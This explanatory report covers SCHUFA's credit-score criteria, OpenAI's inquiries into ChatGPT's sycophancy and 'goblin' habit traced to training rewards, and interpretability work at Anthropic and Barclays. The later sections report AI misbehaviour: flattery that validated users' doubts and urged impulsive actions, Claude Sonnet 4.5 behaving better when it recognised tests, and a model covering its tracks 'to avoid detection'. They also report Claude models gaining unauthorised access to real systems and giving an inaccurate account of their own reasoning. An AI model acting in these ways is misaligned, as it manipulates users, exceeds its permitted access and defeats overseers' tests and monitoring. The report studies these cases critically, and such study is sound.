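A customer in Hesse asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" The points table doesn't answer that question. If Maja had lived in her old home for ten years, the table shows that her points for it fell from 63 to 6 when she moved, but it doesn't explain why a new job in another city should make her a worse customer.

SCHUFA's *Criteria current address* explains the criterion by saying that people who have lived somewhere only briefly are statistically more likely to have payment difficulties. SCHUFA justifies several other criteria in the same way, saying that people who apply for many cards default more often and that people with property loans default less often, partly because a bank has already examined their finances closely. These are reasonable grounds for a prediction, but SCHUFA gives no default rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the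 difference between new and settled residents justifies 94 points.

A correlation is also weak evidence of cause. Staying in the same flat does not make anyone pay their bills. Under the published rules, someone who finishes paying off a mortgage appears to lose 55 points, even though they now owe less.

People have complained that changing banks lowers their score. SCHUFA says it deletes trouble-free accounts and credit cards as soon as the provider reports that the customer has closed them. Suppose someone's only bank contract is a ten-year-old account, and they move to a cheaper bank. Their 49 points for the oldest contract drop to 0, and they lose another 35 if the new account is their first that year. They have then lost 84 points, despite managing an account properly for ten years. The drop reflects the deletion rule as much as any greater risk. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is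 working on a solution.

To accommodate people who shop around, SCHUFA counts several applications within 28 days only once. It says that inquiries now make up about 20% of the score, compared with 40% of the old bank score. Anyone can check the new figure by adding the maximum points for the two inquiry criteria, 117 and 99, which gives 216 of 999, or about 22%.

A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA was treating his stage of life as a risk. Age is not one of the criteria, but several of them measure time. If he opened his first account at 18, he has at most 23 of the 69 points for his oldest bank contract, and he cannot have held a credit card for the 15 years that earn the full 81. Age therefore affects the score indirectly, much as a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. Jäger reports SCHUFA's reply that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a good or outstanding score, and that scores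 can improve quickly. This is fair evidence that young people can get a decent rating, but without the figure for older people it doesn't show how large the disadvantage is.

Some customers told advisers that they now felt forced to choose banks and contracts with the score in mind. SCHUFA partly wants this. Its *Can I improve my scores* advises people to take out one large loan instead of several small ones and to choose financial products they can keep for a long time. But if people keep old credit cards only for the points, the age of a card will gradually become a weaker sign of how they handle money, and SCHUFA will have to revise its table. Companies have always cited this risk to defend secret formulas.

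### Who uses the new score, and what the law now requires

A refused customer who calculates their new score may not be looking at the score the company used. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, around 25% of the companies that bought its industry scores use the new one, including eight of its 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expected this to rise to about 50%, including 25 of the largest 100, by the end of 2026. The rest have until the end of 2028 to switch. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia told Jäger that in the meantime it is unclear which score a company is using and how it came about.

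Even a company that has switched to the new score doesn't have to publish the minimum it requires, and it can add its own criteria. If Maja has 741 points and her bank requires 750, she needs to know both numbers.

From November 2026, Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act gives Germany its first comprehensive legal basis for scoring. According to vzbv, it specifies more precisely how transparent and understandable scoring must be and what data the bureaus may use. It does not replace the GDPR, under which people still have to enforce their individual rights, including the right to an explanation.

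Rules on which data bureaus may use could affect the new score. An earlier version of Section 37a, which the Bundestag first debated in May 2024 but did not pass, would have barred bureaus from using names, social media activity, account information and address data, according to a statement submitted to the Bundestag. The ban on address data might have been meant to stop bureaus judging people by their neighbourhood, which the length of time at an address doesn't reveal. On a broader reading, SCHUFA would have to stop counting that length of time, which is worth up to 94 points. In its June review of customers' complaints, vzbv still listed the use of characteristics unrelated to payment as a problem for lawmakers to resolve, along with the quality of bureaus' models and the treatment of hardship cases.

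It also asked whether the new rules would reliably cover every score that companies buy. After the 2023 ruling, vzbv had pointed out that German law could regulate credit scoring only where a score decisively influences the outcome, and that nobody had defined in general when a score does so. A company might therefore argue that the law does not apply because it treats the score as one factor among several, and a customer would have to find out how much the score had mattered before they could dispute this.

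## OpenAI: tracing ChatGPT's flattery and goblins to training rewards

SCHUFA's customers can add up twelve numbers to see how they got their score, but ChatGPT's users have no similar way to trace its answers. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that writes text a fragment at a time, and OpenAI's staff cannot tell why it wrote something just by reading its code. When it behaves strangely, they can look for the cause in how they trained it.

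OpenAI has published two inquiries of this kind. In 2025, it tentatively attributed a period of flattery by ChatGPT to several training changes that together weakened the influence of the main score used to judge answers. In 2026, it traced ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins to a score meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The evidence for the goblin explanation is much stronger, although the flattery did far more harm.

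### How reward signals shape a language model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a base model already trained on a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses written by people or other models. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt. OpenAI scores these responses using reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

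One reward signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe and another whether users like it. OpenAI gives the signals different weights. The simplest way to combine them would be a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

Here r₁ is the score from the first signal and w₁ is its weight. Suppose a user asks whether a café serving soggy cereal is a good business idea, as somebody did ask ChatGPT in April 2025. The model writes one honest answer and one flattering answer. The main signal prefers honesty, while a second signal, based on users' thumbs up and down, prefers flattery. With invented scores, the totals might be:

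| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with weights of 70% and 30% | Total with weights of 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Training makes honest answers more likely with the first pair of weights and flattering answers more likely with the second, even though the main signal's scores for both answers stay the same. The switch happens when the main signal's weight falls below 62.5%.

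OpenAI uses these scores only during training, so investigators will not find the scores in the finished model. Investigators have to go back to the training records and work out which data and rewards produced the behaviour. This explanation by training history is closer to a global explanation than to a local one.

### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained of absurd praise. ChatGPT replied that the idea for the soggy cereal café "has potential". OpenAI calls this behaviour sycophancy and says that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

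The update had done well in testing, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety. They then gave these to some users in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to different versions. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

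OpenAI also had experts chat with new models before release, in what it called "vibe checks". A few of them thought HH felt off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the update's good test results and decided to release it.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see this was a mistake. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

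OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its pre-launch checks, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it measured thumbs up and down, preferences between answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. If users reward flattery, a model trained partly on their approval will also do well in a test of their approval.

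Accounts differ on how clearly the experts had warned the company. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test reports. In that case, the company's records of its testing would understate what its staff knew.

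### Four explanations of the flattery

OpenAI's explanation changed over several days. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted an employee who blamed a system message with "unintended behavior effects". A leaked copy of the message included an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone. OpenAI later said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

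The longer account, dated 2 May, lists several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and down and attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

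In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's simpler account, OpenAI teams examined how the company had made HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

These explanations can all be partly right, but nothing OpenAI did in public could show how much each cause contributed. Restoring the old version undid every change at once. The new system prompt reduced the flattery, but a prompt can suppress behavior that has another cause.

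OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it was a March update that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later counted among those that were too sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it cannot explain flattery in March. It is not quite certain that the signal was new. In its first statement, OpenAI mentioned teaching its models with thumbs data as though this were normal practice, while in its second it presented the reward signal as an addition.

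A direct test would be to retrain the model with different combinations of the changes and measure flattery in each version. The three named changes give eight combinations, including one with none of them. OpenAI could then use Shapley values to divide the increase in flattery among the three, just as the data scientist at the bank divided the applicant's risk between income and missed payments. This would also show whether the changes were harmful only in combination, as the company suspects. But each version requires its own training run, and OpenAI listed more than three changes.

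### Counting goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a more detailed investigation into a much less serious fault. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began to look for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words in the search. Since the launch, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%.

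The timing suggested that something about GPT-5.1 caused the increase, but didn't show what. A percentage rise also doesn't show how common a word was before, and OpenAI did not find the numbers alarming. OpenAI looked into it again after GPT-5.4, when users and employees noticed many more mentions of creatures.

This time the staff found that the goblins were concentrated among people who had selected the Nerdy personality, one of several styles that ChatGPT offered. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses therefore contained 33.3% of the mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses shows how far the rates differed:

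- Nerdy responses: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7
- All other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.342
- Nerdy compared with the rest: 26.7 ÷ 0.342 = about 78

Nerdy responses thus mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. For example, if 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions of goblins, 200 would be in 2,500 Nerdy responses, or 80 per thousand responses. The remaining 97,500 responses would contain 100, or about one per thousand.

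This very strong correlation has several possible causes, including two that would not involve a fault in training. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games. The personality's system prompt also included instructions to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness, and OpenAI accepts that this is part of the explanation.

OpenAI argued that if the goblins were just an internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, replies that this argument is reasonable but not enough. She thinks internet culture can supply the vocabulary that a reward then reinforces. OpenAI's figures do not conflict with her view, since they concern why the word became more common. Why the word was "goblin" and not "wizard" may need a separate explanation.

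### The reward that favoured creatures

Mentions of goblins and gremlins had risen from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions. Its researchers used Codex, the company's AI coding tool, to compare responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins during reinforcement learning with responses to the same task that did not. They looked at how the reward signals had scored each group.

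The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited. A signal unaffected by creature words would do so in about half of them. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores for creature words in 16. Even with so few datasets, an unaffected signal would reach 16 or more only about once in 75 audits, if the datasets were independent.

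This evidence is better than the correlation with the personality. Both responses answered the same task, so the difference could not have come from nerdy users asking about games. But a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the signal may have been rewarding the playfulness rather than the goblins.

The researchers could run a counterfactual test by taking a response that calls a software fault a "little goblin", changing only those words to "little problem", and scoring it again. If the score fell across thousands of such pairs, the creature words themselves were earning the reward. OpenAI's account does not describe such a test or explain why a signal for nerdiness would favour creatures.

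The percentage is also only a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was. But even a small advantage can matter in reinforcement learning, which applies the same preference repeatedly.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the goblin mentions were in responses without it. The researchers therefore tracked the rate of goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

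To see how this fits with the 78-fold difference, suppose that goblin mentions rose from 20 to 80 per thousand responses with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.25 to 1 without it. Both rates quadrupled, so the Nerdy rate is 80 times the other rate both before and after the increase. Goblin mentions can therefore become more common with and without the prompt while remaining concentrated in one personality.

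The company says the habit transferred from one prompt to others. A neural network uses many of the same internal numbers whichever prompt it receives, so training that changes its style under one prompt can change it under others. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes goblins more common, the model's responses become examples for later supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the habit from them. When staff searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, they found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. They also classed mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

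The examples show that the loop could have operated, but not how much of the increase it caused. The parallel rise would also be expected if some other part of training had encouraged mentions of creatures under every prompt.

Two later events add a little evidence. In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. This intervention supports the view that the personality was producing many of them. In the example above, if the 2,500 Nerdy responses became like the rest, the total would fall from 300 to about 103. But removing a prompt from a finished model cannot show what its training had done. Then GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt.

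OpenAI could test whether the Nerdy reward caused the habit by training two copies of a model identically, except that one copy's reward would ignore creature words. If only the copy with the original reward started mentioning creatures, and did so even without the Nerdy prompt, the reward caused both the habit and its spread. To measure the feedback loop, OpenAI could fine-tune one copy on the old responses and another on the same responses with the creatures removed.

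OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. If later models mention fewer goblins, that will be good evidence that at least one of these measures worked, but it won't show which.

### Too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of the goblin habit. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. The company responded with an instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI also published a command that let Codex users remove the instruction and get the goblins back, acknowledging that it had hidden the habit without removing it.

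OpenAI could not fully apply what it had learned until it trained another model, because the fault was in training it had already started. A lender, by contrast, can correct a faulty input and run its model again.

Training history also does little to explain a single answer. Suppose ChatGPT calls one programmer's bug a "gremlin" and another's a "bug". OpenAI could tell the first programmer that training had rewarded creature metaphors, but the same training produced both answers, so this wouldn't show how the network got from that programmer's question to "gremlin". OpenAI's explanation of the flattery has the same gap. To fill it, researchers need to examine the network's internal activity, with methods like those Anthropic and Barclays have tried.

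### What critics wanted to know

Willison called OpenAI's first statement on flattery "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service outage (Willison (2025)). He was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward for the first time, since it had collected the data for years.

Others thought the second account still left out too much. The essay *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* argues that the account explained the decision to release the update much better than the origin of the flattery. John Pressman, a commentator quoted in the essay, said outsiders could not tell whether this was a deployment mistake or something far more serious. Without the model's weights, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI had slightly unbalanced its rewards or let users' approval dominate them.

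The essay also criticizes OpenAI for never promising to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. It quotes Emmett Shear, a technology executive who thinks no reward should come from users. He argues that a model trained to solve math problems may learn to cheat on them, while one trained on users' reactions will learn to manipulate users. OpenAI answers that the ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is a fair reason to collect the ratings, but the company could use them to find bad answers without rewarding popular ones.

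OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good, which addresses its decision to overrule the testers. But the commercial reasons for favouring popular models remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Some customers also missed the flattery. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users objected, partly because they found its replacement cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

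Criticism of the goblin inquiry has focused more on what it might have missed. *The goblins are the paperclips* points out that OpenAI could find the habit by searching for a single noun. The essay suggests that the effects of rewards often spread beyond their intended setting in ways that are harder to spot, such as a change in how a model formats answers or how often it uses tools. It has no data on how common this is, but OpenAI's report contains a possible example. The original complaint was that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and the report traces the goblins without returning to that complaint.

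Flattery is hard to search for in the same way, which may be one reason OpenAI's account of it was so tentative. Fear of lawsuits may also have contributed, although OpenAI published the account in May 2025, before the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued the company over his death that August.

### Ridicule, lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

Nobody had a legal right to either explanation. Public ridicule was enough to get a first statement about the flattery from OpenAI within days. People were also joking about the Codex instruction on 28 April 2026, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, and OpenAI published its goblin report the next day. It must have done most of the work earlier, so the jokes can at most explain the timing.

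Worries about safety were more serious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was the default for only a few days, so it can't have caused all of these cases, and the reporting does not establish how far ChatGPT caused them. But they show why an explanation limited to one withdrawn update would not satisfy officials.

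In December 2025, a group of state Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. They cited OpenAI's account as evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users can make a model more sycophantic. Among other things, they asked companies that detect such outputs to publish the specific changes they make to training data, fine-tuning and tests, and to accept independent audits. OpenAI comes fairly close to meeting the first request in its goblin report, where it identifies the reward it removed and the data it filtered. But the goblin habit was harmless, and OpenAI does not seem to have published anything as specific about flattery.

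At least five of the states behind the letter later sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that the company had designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young people and that no system could be perfect. It also faces dozens of private lawsuits, one of which alleges that the harm was a foreseeable result of design choices meant to maximise engagement (NJBIZ, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*).

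These claims depend partly on training history. OpenAI describes the April flattery as an unintended result of changes that each looked sensible, while the plaintiffs describe agreeableness as a deliberate product feature. Records of why staff added the thumbs signal, how much weight they gave it and what the testers wrote about HH would help a court decide between these accounts. The lawsuits could therefore reveal details that OpenAI left out of its own account. They also give every AI company a reason to publish less, because Florida has quoted an apology against its author.

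The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand information that companies have not published. It said in late September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and the investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October it sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are orders to supply evidence before any lawsuit. In *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Curi (2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC sought documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

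The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Reports of the demands don't mention flattery or goblins. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it can compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew. It may be able to conclude that the marketing was misleading without finding out why a model misbehaved, much as New York's regulator could test Goldman Sachs's credit decisions without understanding the model.

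On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency did not identify them. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

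## Anthropic and Barclays: examining a language model's internal activity

Researchers examine the numbers a network computes between receiving a question and answering it. They do this to explain individual answers, which OpenAI's training records could not explain. Anthropic uses this method on its own model, Claude, partly to investigate cases where Claude has misbehaved. Two analysts at Barclays have tried it on other companies' models, hoping to warn a bank before an AI agent does something risky.

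A language model splits text into fragments called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Anyone who has the model can record all the activations, but each layer produces thousands per token, and none has a label.

### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's activations. Suppose a bank's AI assistant can send emails, and a data scientist wants to know when it is about to send one. She collects a few thousand moments from past conversations, records the activations at each and notes whether an email followed. She then fits this formula:

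p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a single number. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a probability.

With only three activations, x might be (2, −1, 0.5) and w might be (1.5, 0.5, −1), with b at −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, which σ converts to a 73% chance of an email.

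If the probe does well on conversations it was not trained on, the activations contain information about whether an email will follow, but the model may not use that information. A probe might detect an applicant's postcode in a model's activations even if the postcode does not affect the model's decision. The probe may also have learned to detect the topic of invoices instead of upcoming emails, if most of the emails in the data scientist's examples were about invoices.

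### Splitting activations into features

Networks are harder to read because a single neuron often stands for more than one thing. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to store than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a paper on language models in finance, give the standard equations:

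h = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec h

The first equation turns the activations x into a longer list, h, which gives the strength of each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second equation tries to rebuild the original activations from the features, and x′ is the result. W_enc and W_dec are tables of numbers that the autoencoder learns by minimising a loss:

L = ‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

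The first term is the squared error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of all the feature strengths, multiplied by α, a number the researcher chooses.

Suppose x is (3, 4). The autoencoder uses two features: one contributes (1, 1) per unit of strength and has strength 2, and the other contributes (1, 1.5) per unit and has strength 1. Together they give (3, 3.5), so the squared error is 0.25. If α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 times the total strength of 3, or 0.30, and the loss is 0.55. A perfect copy that needed a total strength of 6 would have a loss of 0.60. Because training minimizes the loss, it favors the simpler description, even though that description loses some information.

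Researchers still have to find out what each feature means. Usually a language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and suggests a label, such as "references to London". These labels can be wrong or too narrow. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that sparse autoencoders have taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves", and describes a newer tool that turns activations directly into text.

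Some researchers doubt that networks need untangling. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the early evidence for superposition came from flaws in old image models and weak tools for studying them. He reports that in the last layer of an improved image model, 99–100% of the neurons are easy to interpret. He calls his view a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could study a network's own neurons and avoid the errors that an autoencoder introduces.

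### Changing a feature to test a cause

Probes and sparse autoencoders only observe the network. A feature for "email" might be active whenever the assistant sends an email, but so might features for "office" and "polite greeting". Researchers cannot tell from observation alone which features led to the email and which merely accompanied it.

To test for a cause, the researcher changes a feature while the model is running. She adds an amount Δh to the feature strengths, rebuilds the activations and lets the remaining layers continue from there:

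x̂′ = W_dec(h + Δh)

In the example above, setting the first feature to zero changes the rebuilt activations from (3, 3.5) to (1, 1.5). She runs the model once with each set of activations. The two runs differ only in that feature, so if the assistant sends the email in the first run and not in the second, the feature caused it to send the email. The data scientist used the same reasoning when she changed a loan applicant's missed payments from three to one and ran the bank's model again.

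She should compare the altered run with the run that uses the rebuilt activations, not with the original run (3, 4), because the autoencoder's errors could otherwise account for part of the change. A large alteration can also put the network into a state that never occurs in practice, much as SHAP can generate impossible loan applicants. If nothing changes, the feature may still matter, because the network may be able to reach the same answer another way. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will alter the model's behaviour, so even a feature with a clear label may have very little effect.

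Researchers can also intervene in a model's activity without an autoencoder. Tatsat and Shater had GPT-2 Small, an early language model, complete sentences such as "If a company's revenue grows steadily, its stock price will likely". They ran the model on a normal sentence and on a corrupted version, then copied activations from the normal run into the corrupted one. They counted an activation as important if copying it made the right answer more likely. The most influential parts were in layers 8 and 10 of the model's 12, while some parts of layer 9 pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The experiment shows which parts affected the prediction, but not what they represent.

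### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic combined these ideas in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute made of features, then traced which features strengthened which others in producing an answer. They checked parts of the resulting explanation by altering features in the real model.

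The researchers found that Claude used two methods in parallel when it added 36 and 59. One estimated the answer at roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the tracing showed no sign of it. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learned to describe arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic by itself during training.

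Claude's account was plausible and the answer was right, so someone who saw only the conversation would have had no reason to doubt the account. A bank that asked a language model why it had recommended refusing a loan would face the same problem, with more at stake. In the earlier test on mortgage applications, a model cited credit history that nobody had given it, which suggests that models can make up such reasons.

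The researchers said that tracing gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of what the model had computed, and a person needed hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. These figures are from early 2025 and the tools have changed since, but at that rate a company could not have promised an explanation to every customer who asked for one.

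### A safety test that Claude recognised

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it for behavior such as deceiving users, and reports the results in a document called a system card. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from 2025 in which examining the model's internal activity changed the result of such a test.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, an unexpected improvement. It was unclear whether the model had become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

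Anthropic's interpretability researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers that corresponds to a concept in the model's activations. Researchers often make one by taking the model's average activations on texts that involve the concept and subtracting the average on texts that don't. Anthropic's team subtracted the vector for the concept of being evaluated from Sonnet 4.5's activations and ran the tests again. The rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

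The researchers' intervention gives better evidence than a probe could have. A probe might have shown that Sonnet 4.5 represented the tests as tests, but not that this affected its behaviour. The result could also mean that subtracting any vector disrupts a model and makes it behave worse, which researchers can check by subtracting random vectors of the same size. Nanda and colleagues say the method only partly removed the problem, so the true rate could have been higher than 8%.

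Anthropic still launched Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, but the finding meant that nobody could take the 0% at face value. Without the intervention, the company would have explained its perfect score incorrectly.

Anthropic has since reported that one of its models ran commands to clean up after itself, in an account quoted by the podcast host Wiblin. Features "related to strategic manipulation" were active at the time, and a label derived from the activations described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection". This is alarming, but it doesn't show that those features caused the clean-up. To test that, researchers would need to suppress them and see whether the model still did it.

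According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Companies monitor their models partly by reading that written reasoning, which becomes less useful if a model can solve problems without it. This is a reason to expect more research into models' internal activity.

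### Investigating break-ins

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic also had to explain four real cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected Claude to the real internet.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, staff assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noticed that the search had missed some transcripts. These contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious.

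A search like this can show what happened and how often, as OpenAI's count of goblins did, but finding out why is much harder. If Claude had treated the outside systems as part of the simulation, most of the blame would fall on the people who set up the test. It would be more worrying if the model had registered that the systems were real and carried on.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute reported in August 2026 that in nine of 43 runs the model had gone beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October, alongside an independent report.

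Lindsey cites both investigations to explain why Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. The team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes catching misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. He writes that the key question in an investigation is often what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation drove the decision.

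Another reason he gives is that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and the team wants to be able to predict this. The team's work would then connect a model's internal activity with its training history, which OpenAI studied separately.

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring the results. Both teams still do basic research, but neither now treats a complete explanation of a large model as its main goal. They are among the best-resourced groups in the field, so a company that merely buys such a model should not expect to explain it completely.

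### METR's judgement of Anthropic's account

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from models it had by 15 July. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case through a series of linked claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, a problem that Sonnet 4.5 had exposed. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, although the arithmetic example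 is a reason not to rely on a model's account of itself.

METR gave an outside opinion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

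So METR accepted the conclusion but not much of the explanation. Unlike New York's regulator, which could check Goldman Sachs's past decisions, METR was judging the chance of a catastrophe that had not happened. Its reassurance also holds only for a limited time, because it depends on what models could not do in July 2026.

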